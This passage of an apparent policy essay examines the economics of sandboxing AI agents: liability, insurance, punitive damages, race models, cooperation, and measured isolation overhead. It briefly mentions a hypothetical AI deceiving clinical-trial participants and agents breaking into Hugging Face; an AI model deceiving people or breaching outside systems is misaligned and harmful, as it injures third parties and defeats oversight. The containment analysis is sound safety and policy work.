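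Taxpayers have a better reason to pay for public goods, which many people can use at once and nobody can easily be kept from using. Free sandbox code, published tests and reports of security flaws come close to being public goods, unlike a processor that isolates one firm's agent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that deployers do too little verification, the work of checking what AI systems do, because each pays the full cost of its own checking while the resulting tools and safety knowledge help everyone.

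Public money could pay for open sandbox software that any laptop owner can install. The case for public funding is weaker for a hosted agent, because the vendor can spread the cost of its system across its customers, and a grant might only replace money the vendor would have spent anyway. Using public money to compensate for damage is more contentious than using it for prevention. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses while firms keep the profits. Firms would then also have less reason to prevent accidents.

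### Mandates, strict liability and negligence

Under a mandate, the regulator orders firms to use a sandbox. This works even if no victim sues, but the regulator has to know which sandbox to require. In the earlier example, the lighter sandbox was better value for society, so a rule requiring the heavier one would waste $15,000 a year. The rule would waste much more if it also covered agents that sort invoices on isolated machines.

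Strict liability lets the firm choose its sandbox. If the firm had to pay for all $25 million of damage from an accident, and had the money to do so, it would take all of society's losses into account and choose the lighter sandbox without being told to. A court would only need to establish that the agent caused the damage.

Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts treat a sandbox as reasonable care, the firm has a strong reason to install one. But victims then bear the losses that the sandbox fails to prevent. Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) showed that a party that takes reasonable care will therefore engage in a risky activity too much.

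Suppose the agent's work is worth $300,000 a year. Confinement and the remaining accidents cost society $325,000 with the heavier sandbox and $310,000 with the lighter one, so it would be better not to run the agent. Under negligence, a firm with the heavier sandbox pays $200,000 for it and expects $25,000 of losses of its own, so it runs the agent at a profit. Under strict liability, the firm would bear the full cost and stop running the agent.

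### Firms that cannot pay for the damage

Liability works only if the firm can pay for all the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed parties who can't. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because nobody can collect more. Such people take too little care and engage in risky activities too often.

Suppose the firm in the example is strictly liable for everything but can lose at most $10 million. The sandbox lowers the chance of losing that sum by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth only $150,000 a year to the firm, so it still declines to spend $200,000 on it.

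The table shows how much two firms would save each year by installing the $200,000 sandbox. A firm installs it if the saving is larger than the cost. The insurance covers the $20 million of damage to outsiders, at a premium equal to the expected loss.

| Rule | Firm that can pay $25 million | Firm with at most $10 million to lose |
|---|---|---|
| No liability to outsiders | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Strict liability | $375,000 | $150,000 |
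| Negligence, if the sandbox counts as reasonable care | $475,000 | $175,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, if the insurer can check for a sandbox | $375,000 | $375,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, if the insurer cannot check | $75,000 | $75,000 |

Shavell found that negligence gives poor firms a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because taking care removes their liability rather than just making it less likely. A firm with $12 million to lose would install the sandbox under negligence but not under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability gives the stronger incentive when precautions cost money, a case Shavell's model leaves out. The sandbox does cost money, but less than 2% of the $12 million, which is too little to change the firm's choice.

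*Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) found that the kind of precaution also matters. A sandbox may limit the damage from an agent's accidents without making them rarer. If it cut the damage per accident from $25 million to $12.5 million, society would save $250,000 a year. The firm with $10 million would save nothing, because it would lose all $10 million in either case.

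Compulsory insurance can restore the missing incentive, but only if the insurer can tell whether the agent is in a sandbox and sets the premium accordingly. Otherwise, installing a sandbox saves the firm with $10 million only $75,000, half of what it would save without insurance. Shavell expected insurers to find it easier to check for equipment than to monitor behaviour. An insurer can confirm that a sandbox exists on the day the policy starts, but it may never learn that an employee later opened it to the whole internet. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, is more hopeful, arguing from the example of nuclear power that insurers facing rare, enormous losses can act partly as regulators because they have reason to model the risks and encourage safer designs.

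The law can also extend liability to a richer party that controls the firm's behaviour. If a small company runs its agent on a large vendor's machines, making the vendor liable as well puts more money at stake and gives the vendor a reason to insist on isolation. This works less well for an agent that runs on a laptop, because the agent's developer can't easily see what the company allows it to do.

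### Levies and free software

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a tax on the tokens people buy from AI companies. At a 10% rate, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. They want to protect public revenue and living standards as AI replaces workers, and they say economists still need to model how much of the tax companies would pass on. They would tax only final consumption, not AI services that one business sells to another, so the tax would not cover many of the agents that might need a sandbox.

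Even a broader token tax wouldn't encourage sandboxing, because the rate would be the same for confined and unconfined agents. The tax could fund shared security tools, or the government could offer a discount for confined use. A discount would require inspectors to check the sandbox, which is much harder than counting tokens.

Free or subsidised software lowers the cost of the sandbox instead of raising the cost of going without one. In the example, the firm would install the lighter sandbox if free software saved it slightly more than $10,000 a year in labour, but it would need a subsidy of more than $125,000 to install the heavier one. Neither approach depends on whether the firm could pay for an accident. But some of the money would go to firms that would have installed a sandbox anyway, and free software does not help a firm whose main objection is that its confined agent gets less work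 done.

### Weil's proposal for near misses

Every firm is judgment-proof for the largest disasters, meaning that it could not pay the full damages. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company that created it, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm might be even larger. Weil therefore wants courts to charge companies for catastrophic risks when smaller accidents reveal them, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation.

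Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

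Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the defendant should have expected to cause. EP measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's kind of injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms. In the clinical trial, CP / CT is one hundredth, so if EP equals EA, the formula gives $20 million.

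That result treats the $10 million of harm as certain. If the accident had a 10% chance of happening, the expected harm would be $1 million, and the formula would award each participant $200 million, or $20 billion in total. The award must be that large for the company to pay $2 billion on average. But a $20 billion award would bankrupt most companies, which brings back the problem the proposal is meant to solve. Weil would therefore require developers to carry insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy cover nor insure itself couldn't deploy the system.

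Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who consider liability a useful supplement to regulation. They worry that courts move too slowly, that some developers will ignore the threat of a lawsuit, and that strict liability could discourage innovation. Weil agrees that legislatures should set the rules early, but he argues that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise AI's wider benefits directly.

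In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that such punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. He also doubts that courts could estimate the risk consistently, and he expects companies to see good lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety measures. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. This is a fair answer to the objection that the estimates are uncertain, but it doesn't address Trout's complaint that a developer can't tell in advance what a jury will decide.

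Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on risk estimates from a survey of experts and the developers themselves. The fees would help fund safety research. A company would know the fee before it started training. But because deployers install sandboxes long after training, a sandbox would lower the fee only if the experts had taken it into account in their estimates.

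Another objection is that a company might use sandboxes to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts this danger and says courts should therefore give EP heavy weight. Under his formula, a sandbox that stopped only minor accidents would reduce a company's compensation payments but not its expected punitive damages, unless it prevented every accident that could lead to a lawsuit. Weil concedes that his approach fails if such warning accidents are unlikely before a catastrophe.

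The alternative is for the government to cover the largest losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests copying US nuclear power, where insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. In return, the government could demand better security. Weil rejects this model because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. Weil therefore thinks developers should bear the full risk, so that they have a reason to find out. Trout points out that the nuclear scheme's fee for government cover depended on a plant's maximum output, so an operator couldn't reduce it by running the plant more carefully.

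### When developers and the public disagree about risk

Guerreiro and colleagues found a weakness in liability unrelated to bankruptcy. In their model, a developer can first release a product to a limited number of users, which may reveal how much it harms other people, and then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. If the developer and the public agree about the risk, charging the developer for actual damage leads it to make the best choices for society. If the developer is more optimistic than the public, it expects to pay less and releases the product too widely.

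Likewise, in the sandbox example, a firm that estimated the yearly chance of an accident at 0.5% instead of 2% would value the sandbox at about $94,000 and decline it, even if it were fully liable and able to pay all the damages.

A tax set in advance could correct for this optimism, but the regulator would need to know what the developer believes, and developers would exaggerate their pessimism to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should instead decide whether a product needs a limited test and how many people may take part, then approve or withdraw the product based on the results. This approach reaches the best outcome in their model even when developers can't pay for all the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues call the limited test a "sandbox", although the system doesn't run in a closed computing environment.

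The result depends on assuming that the regulator's view of the risk is correct. Weil thinks regulators understand AI less well than the companies building it and must act before they can learn from an accident. Liability is too weak when companies are too optimistic, but badly informed regulators will mandate the wrong things. The model can't show whether liability leads to better sandboxes, because the developer in it chooses only how many people use the product and can't make it safer. Guerreiro and colleagues also acknowledge that dominant firms might capture the regulator and that high compliance costs could stifle innovation.

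### Small firms

Fixed compliance costs can favour large firms. If every deployer must spend $50,000 setting up an approved sandbox, the cost is 5% of revenue for a firm with sales of $1 million and 0.005% for one with sales of $1 billion. The large firm may then gain customers because of the rule, even though it also has to pay for a sandbox.

Financial requirements can exclude small firms as well. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers an activity with a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Full insurance would cost $10,000, the expected harm. A start-up that expected to earn $15,000 from the activity but had only $8,000 in the bank couldn't buy the policy, although society would gain from its work. Requiring the start-up to hold $1 million in assets would be harsher still. Shavell concludes that the best requirement may be less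 than the full harm.

A law can also scale duties to a firm's revenue or to the capability of its systems. A revenue threshold is easy to administer and protects small firms from fixed costs. But it exempts the firms least able to pay for an accident, and it gives large firms a reason to move risky agents into small subsidiaries. Duties scaled to capability, like Weil's insurance requirement, match the danger more closely. For deployers, such duties should also depend on what the agent can access, since the same model is far more dangerous with a hospital's passwords than with a folder of public code.

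A two-person company running a powerful agent with wide access would still face heavy duties under this approach. It can do as much damage as a large company but can pay for less of it. Its small size is a reason to help with the cost of a sandbox, through free software or a grant, but a poor reason to exempt it from using one.

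## Competition between firms: models of whether restraint lasts

A firm may pay for a sandbox that loses it money because its owners care about people outside the firm. In the earlier example, this would cost the firm $125,000 a year. Whether it can keep paying depends partly on its rivals. If they skip the sandbox and sell a cheaper or more capable agent, the careful firm may lose the customers whose payments fund its sandbox.

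Economists and philosophers have studied this problem mainly through models of a race to build very powerful AI. These models predict what firms would do under certain assumptions, and they contain no data on what firms have done. Most also assume that safety slows development, so they apply only by analogy to sandboxes around finished products.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions don't affect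 the outcome.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when:

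s = μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. For example, with μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would take every precaution, but five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, leaving a 60% chance of disaster.

Knowledge of capabilities changes the result. The table applies the paper's formulas to μ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
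|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes few precautions if the second team is close behind. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

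The important number for sandboxing is μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, notes that when μ is high, a firm probably has to sacrifice a smaller share of its score to reach a given level of safety. A cheap sandbox would also reduce that sacrifice. The paper also suggests that firms might have low enmity, because a firm that comes second may not lose much and a disaster could damage the wider economy they all depend on.

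The model fits sandboxing poorly in one respect, because it assumes a single winner whose safety alone determines the outcome. In practice, many firms sell agents at the same time, and any of those agents can cause an accident.

### Choosing how much an AI may do

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets every firm bring a product to market. Each firm chooses x, which in the AI case measures what its system may do independently. A higher x makes the product stronger. But there is also an unknown danger level, the same for everyone, and if any firm's x reaches it, a catastrophe destroys them all. Otherwise, firm i wins the competition with probability:

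x<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup> / (x<sub>1</sub><sup>α</sup> + x<sub>2</sub><sup>α</sup> + … + x<sub>N</sub><sup>α</sup>)

N is the number of firms, and α measures how much a stronger product raises a firm's chance of winning. If α is close to 0, all the firms have nearly the same chance, and if it is very large, the firm with the strongest product almost always wins.

In Polborn's model, the loosest firm alone determines the risk of catastrophe. If a firm restricts its AI more tightly than a rival does, the extra restraint protects nobody and lowers the firm's own chance of winning, so it loosens its restrictions to match the rival's. All firms therefore end up equally restrictive, even if some fear the catastrophe much more than others. The firm that most wants to win determines how much restraint they can sustain.

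In Polborn's numerical example, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. The best outcome that two firms can sustain carries a 6.7% chance of catastrophe when α = 3 and a 42% chance when α = 30. A firm with no rivals would choose a lower risk than either. The two firms may not reach even these outcomes, because the model has another stable outcome in which everyone abandons restraint completely.

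In the main version of Polborn's model, a firm that restrains itself makes its product weaker but pays nothing directly for machines or engineers. The result is therefore more about lost usefulness than the cost of running a sandbox.

### Whose sandbox protects whom

The firms in Polborn's model face what Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, calls a weakest-link problem. The paper compares three ways a system's reliability can depend on the work of several people, using a city's defences as an illustration.

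In the total-effort case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, as a wall's strength might depend on the combined work of its builders. The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and everyone else free rides. That person considers only their own benefit, so total effort is lower than would be best for society.

In the weakest-link case, the city's wall is only as good as its lowest point. Nobody gains by building higher than the least willing person, so that person determines how safe the city can be. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters. One person builds it, and the others again free ride.

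When people's costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone with very low costs, which makes the system more reliable in the total-effort case. It is also more likely to include someone with very high costs, which makes the system less reliable in the weakest-link case.

A sandbox reduces the harm from one firm's agent but not from a careless rival's, so it doesn't exactly fit any of the three cases. Suppose ten firms each run the agent from the earlier example, which causes society an expected loss of $500,000 a year without a sandbox and $125,000 with one. The total expected loss is $5 million a year if no firm uses a sandbox, $1.25 million if all do, and $1.625 million if one refuses, so nine firms achieve 90% of the possible benefit. Losses add up across firms, as effort does in the total-effort case, but the nine can't make up for the tenth by spending more on their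 own sandboxes.

The weakest-link case applies when one failure is enough to harm everyone and the careless firm is by far the most likely to cause it. Polborn's shared danger level creates this case. Agents that trust one another's messages can also create it, since an attacker who takes over the least protected agent may be able to use it against the rest. Sandbox software that everyone can copy is closer to the best-shot case, because all firms can adopt the best design.

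One firm's restraint is therefore worthwhile for preventing ordinary, independent accidents, such as deleted databases and leaked passwords, but it does much less to prevent a catastrophe that a single careless firm could cause.

### Whether more rivals add danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into safety makes "doom" less likely, but it takes longer to reach AGI and is less likely to get there first. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to lead to doom.

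The model also has a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

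In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, extra rivals lowered the chance of catastrophe, from 6.7% with two firms to 2.6% with ten when α = 3. A firm's own destruction is just as bad for it however many rivals it has ("dead is dead", as Polborn puts it), and with more rivals, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide the winner. In the 2026 model, firms instead divide their resources between speed and safety, so a firm can gain speed only by giving up safety.

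The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to whether firms will keep using sandboxes. How much a firm gains by being slightly less careful than its rivals matters more. Neither model includes customers who might prefer a sandboxed agent, and both treat the harm as a disaster that the firms share. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on a company outside the race, a kind of externality that these models leave out.

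### What one careful firm can achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares one firm's restraint with a rule that binds every firm. In Gan's main scenario, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, they pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen that period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

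A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger 33 times as much as the common rule requires. This is partly because each laboratory counts only its share of the danger it adds, but in this scenario the prize for arriving first matters more. If an early arrival were half as decisive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the three laboratories would race at that speed.

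If one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. For small acts of restraint, the rivals' response depends on the number of laboratories and on how large the prize is compared with what each laboratory would keep if it lost. With two laboratories, the rival always slows a little. With three, the rivals slow if the prize is more than three times that amount and speed up if it is smaller. With four, the prize must be more than eight times that amount for the rivals to slow. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too.

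Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%, partly because the laboratories respond by racing faster. A mandatory sandbox could likewise lose some of its effect if it led owners to take more risks.

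Economists disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster restrains competing firms. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the same risk appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out when each decides when to deploy, so even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by contrast, firms that face a high risk relative to their profits prefer to stop if, and only if, their rivals stop. The disagreement is largely about whether a firm can make itself safer by stopping, which it can if its rival will stop too, but not if the rival will create the same danger anyway.

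*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) suggests that whether restraint lasts depends on the size of the danger. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is stable, and two firms that start level can't sustain a permanent slowdown. The paper considers only strategies based on the firms' current positions, so neither firm can punish the other merely for having broken a promise. Even so, the result suggests that fear of a shared disaster won't make firms pay to prevent everyday accidents.

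### How restraint could last

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make it easier for AI developers to cooperate. An invented example with two vendors shows how these conditions work. If both use sandboxes, each earns $20 million a year. If one drops its sandbox, it earns $24 million and the other earns $15 million. If both drop their sandboxes, accidents drive customers away and each earns $17 million.

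- Shared upside is what both gain from being careful, here $20 million each.
- Shared downside is what both suffer if neither is careful. The worse it is, the more reason they have to cooperate.
- Advantage is what a vendor gains by dropping its sandbox while its rival keeps one, here $4 million.
- Exposure is what a vendor risks by staying careful while its rival doesn't. Here it would earn $2 million less than if it had dropped its sandbox too.
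- Trust is each vendor's confidence that the other will be careful.

Cooperation is easiest when advantage and exposure are low and the other three are high. If the vendors met only once, each would drop its sandbox, because it would earn $4 million more by doing so if its rival were careful and $2 million more if its rival were not.

Restraint can last if the vendors compete year after year. Each vendor could promise to keep its sandbox for as long as the other does. A vendor that cheats gains $4 million in the first year and loses $3 million in every later year. Cheating is unprofitable if the vendor values a dollar next year at 57 cents or more today. If the rival takes two years to notice, the figure rises to 76 cents. If two years of cheating would win the whole market permanently, the threat of later punishment doesn't deter cheating.

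*Racing to Ruin* points out that the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are static, so firms can't watch one another and respond over time. But adding time doesn't guarantee cooperation. The paper finds that when firms can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out, hoping the other will give up first.

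Being able to check a rival's sandbox is valuable, even though Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous. Their model concerns knowledge of capability, which gives a firm a reason to cut corners when it learns that a rival is close behind. The firm has one less reason to do so if it knows that the rival still confines its agents. An inspector could confirm this, at least on the day of the inspection, without revealing how strong either firm's next model is.

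Buyers can support restraint without any agreement between vendors. A hospital might pay more for a confined agent because a leak of patient records would cost it far more than the higher price. Reputation can also support restraint, since a vendor known for careful work has more to lose from a public accident. Both work only if buyers can tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Otherwise, a vendor can sell a sandbox full of openings at the same price as a careful rival's.

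A common standard would help buyers compare products and help each vendor know what to expect from the others. Varian makes the point about vendors' expectations for the weakest-link case, where a single careless firm can undo everyone else's precautions. Many levels of effort are stable in that case, including very low ones, and a legal standard of care can lead every firm to the best of them. Strict liability generally does not, so Varian recommends a negligence rule. Weil prefers strict liability, which therefore has a disadvantage in weakest-link cases.

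### The cost compared with the profit margin

How much a firm can spend on restraint depends on its margin, the difference between its price and its costs. Suppose a vendor charges $100 a month for an agent that costs $90 to provide. If the price stays the same, a sandbox costing $1 a month takes a tenth of the vendor's profit, which committed owners might accept for years. With a $12 sandbox, the vendor would lose $2 a month on every subscription. A vendor that earned $50 per subscription could afford either sandbox.

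Competition can take away this choice. If rivals without sandboxes cut their price to $90, the careful vendor loses money even on the $1 sandbox, unless customers will pay $1 more for it. Small costs are easier to pass on, because fewer buyers will switch vendors over $1 than over $12. Investors may cover the losses for a time, but they are less likely to if a rival is using its profits to build a better product.

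Lost usefulness can matter more than the sandbox's price. If an agent does work worth $1,000 a month to a customer and confinement makes it 5% less productive, the customer loses $50 a month, far more than either sandbox costs. Even a free sandbox would drive customers away unless they valued the protection at $50 a month or more. But if confinement lets the customer's staff stop approving each action by hand, the customer may save more than $50 a month and prefer the confined agent, in which case the vendor loses no business by confining it.

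Pessimists are therefore right about sandboxes that cost more than the profit margin or make an agent much less valuable, especially where buyers can't judge security and a short lead could win the market for good. Babcock and colleagues' prediction that no one would accept heavy containment in a race applies to these sandboxes. Optimists have the better argument about light sandboxes that cost a small part of the margin, sold to customers who would themselves suffer from an accident and can check what they are buying. Between these extremes, firms may keep their sandboxes only if their main rivals visibly do the same or a common rule requires it.

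## Measured computing costs of isolation

Whether a vendor can afford to keep a sandbox depends partly on how much computing the sandbox uses. Researchers have measured this for several grades of isolation, mostly by testing software they built themselves. Their papers cover both the cost of hosting, which a firm pays with or without a sandbox, and the overhead that isolation adds. Hosting usually costs much more than isolation in these measurements.

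### Hosting cost

*TideSand* reports that hosting's share of total cost ranged from 16.4% for GPT-6 Sol to 74.2% for GPT-6 Luna. These figures exclude tasks that need graphics processors, and the paper doesn't state the machine rates behind them.

Token prices explain most of the gap in hosting share between Sol and Luna. OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens sent to GPT-6 Sol and $10 per million received, and Luna costs a twentieth as much. If Luna had used as many tokens and as much machine time as Sol, its lower prices alone would have raised the hosting share from 16.4% to about 80%.

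Much of this money pays for idle machines. An agent sends its latest results to the model, waits for a reply, and then runs the command it contains. That command may need eight processor cores for a few seconds. The cores have almost no work while the model prepares its next reply, but a typical sandbox reserves them until the whole task ends. When TideSand's developers reserved machines this way for a set of scientific tasks, the processors were 23% busy on average over six hours, and the sandboxes never used more than a fifth of the memory.

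Sharing reduces the waste, because two agents that each need a core every other second can take turns on one. But several agents may need the same cores at once, which slows all their commands. TideSand avoids this by holding back a model's reply that contains a demanding command until the machine has room to run it. From inside the sandbox, the delay looks the same as a slow model. If memory runs short, the system moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk and restores it before the next command. It can also stop a command that overloads the machine and run it again later.

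TideSand's developers recorded agents working on 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They then replayed the recordings on a 64-core Amazon cloud machine, so that every method of sharing the machine ran the same commands. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as full reservation.

Cruder sharing sometimes completed even more commands, but it distorted the agents' measurements. One benchmark scores agents on how fast their programs run. When the developers rescored the same finished programs on a crudely shared machine, the scores were 77% higher on average than under full reservation and varied enormously between tasks. With TideSand, they were 4% lower than under full reservation.

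A firm might save less than these figures suggest. They compare sharing with reserving full resources for each sandbox, but commercial hosts such as E2B and Modal already let sandboxes share memory or processors. Sharing also requires many agents, so it doesn't help a programmer who runs a single agent on a laptop.

Memory is harder to share than processor time because a sandbox holds on to memory while it waits. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) traced a coding agent whose memory use rose by 469 MB during one command and stayed at about 150 MB while it waited for the model. If too many sandboxes use this much memory at once, the machine runs out and tasks fail. The paper's system deletes idle sandboxes when memory is short, provided it has saved everything needed to rebuild them.

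On a virtual machine with four processors and 8 GB of memory, a batch of scientific tasks took 7.9 minutes with this system and 43.4 minutes without any controls. The uncontrolled run took longer mainly because failed tasks had to start again. But few firms would run a crowded machine with no controls. Zhang and colleagues found a roughly twofold gain over the best fixed limit on the number of agents.

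Sandboxes need less storage when tasks can share an image, the stored copy from which each new sandbox starts. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a single image of about 1.1 GB for all tasks. They cite up to 6 TB for coding agents that need a separate image for each of thousands of tasks.

Cheng and colleagues also cut token use by up to eight times on long documents by putting the documents in the sandbox's files instead of in the prompt. This could save more than the machine costs. But they compared a model that had a sandbox with a model that had no computer, so the saving comes from having a computer, and an unconfined one should save just as many tokens.

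### Overhead of the lighter grades

*Sandlock* applies operating-system rules to a single program on Linux. In its developers' tests on a workstation with a six-core laptop processor and 8 GB of memory, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds to start and finish, roughly 5 milliseconds longer than without the sandbox. The same command took about 44 times as long in Docker, the most widely used container software, as in Sandlock.

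These delays matter if an agent gets a new sandbox for every command. Over two hundred commands, Sandlock would add one second and Docker nearly a minute. If the agent keeps one sandbox for the whole task, as agents commonly do, the delay occurs only once. Stronger isolation doesn't always mean a slower start. *Sandlock* lists approximate start-up times of 100 milliseconds for a microVM, 200 for gVisor and 300 for a version of Docker that runs without administrator rights.

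Once a program is running, the overhead depends on what it does. The developers ran Redis, a database that handles many small requests, and found no measurable slowdown under Sandlock. Docker handled only about 76% as many requests. Sandlock was slower when network rules named particular hosts, because a supervising program then has to check each message. A small message and its reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20, while Docker added no delay. The extra 35 microseconds are trivial compared with a call to a model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

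*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports figures for gVisor, a substitute kernel for containers, from a healthcare technology company with nine agents. gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, which is at most 1% of the model's fastest reply time. It makes reading a file from start to finish 20% to 40% slower.

These numbers are plausible but weakly supported. Maiti does not describe any test or hardware. He also says in one passage that the company runs its agents under gVisor, and in another that it is still moving to that design. The slower file reads barely affect an agent that mostly calls a model, but they could matter more for an agent that searches a large archive, which may spend much of its time reading files.

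### Overhead of confidential virtual machines

The strongest grades of isolation measured use confidential virtual machines, which the processor shields from the host. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent and its model in two of these machines on one device. The design is meant to protect the agent's code and the model from the device's owner and from each other, but the same hardware can also confine an agent.

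No commercial chip yet had the Arm feature they needed, so they approximated it on a Radxa Rock 5B, a small single-board computer. They tested a chatbot and a trip planner, each with two small models, and took the median time of nine queries. The chatbot with the smaller model took 93.45 seconds to answer when everything ran as ordinary programs, 96.29 seconds in two ordinary virtual machines and 98.25 seconds in two confidential ones. The total slowdown was 5.14%, the largest of the four combinations. (For the trip planner with the larger model, the paper prints 4.08%, but its own times give 4.95%.)

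In three of the four combinations, moving from ordinary programs to ordinary virtual machines caused more of the slowdown than moving from ordinary to confidential virtual machines. The model ran on the same board, so no delays from a remote model could hide the overhead. But the test spent nearly all its time on the model's arithmetic, which virtual machines slow very little, so the 5% can't be used to predict the overhead for an agent that mostly moves files or data.

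*Airlock*, by some of the same researchers, tests more varied work. The agent and its supervisor run in separate confidential virtual machines, so every file or network request has to cross between them. The baseline runs both in one confidential virtual machine, so the results measure the overhead of separating them, not the full overhead of confining an agent.

The test used a similar Radxa board, with GPT-6.1 Sol running on OpenAI's servers. Agents did 12 tasks, including analysing images and searching the web, six times each in both arrangements.

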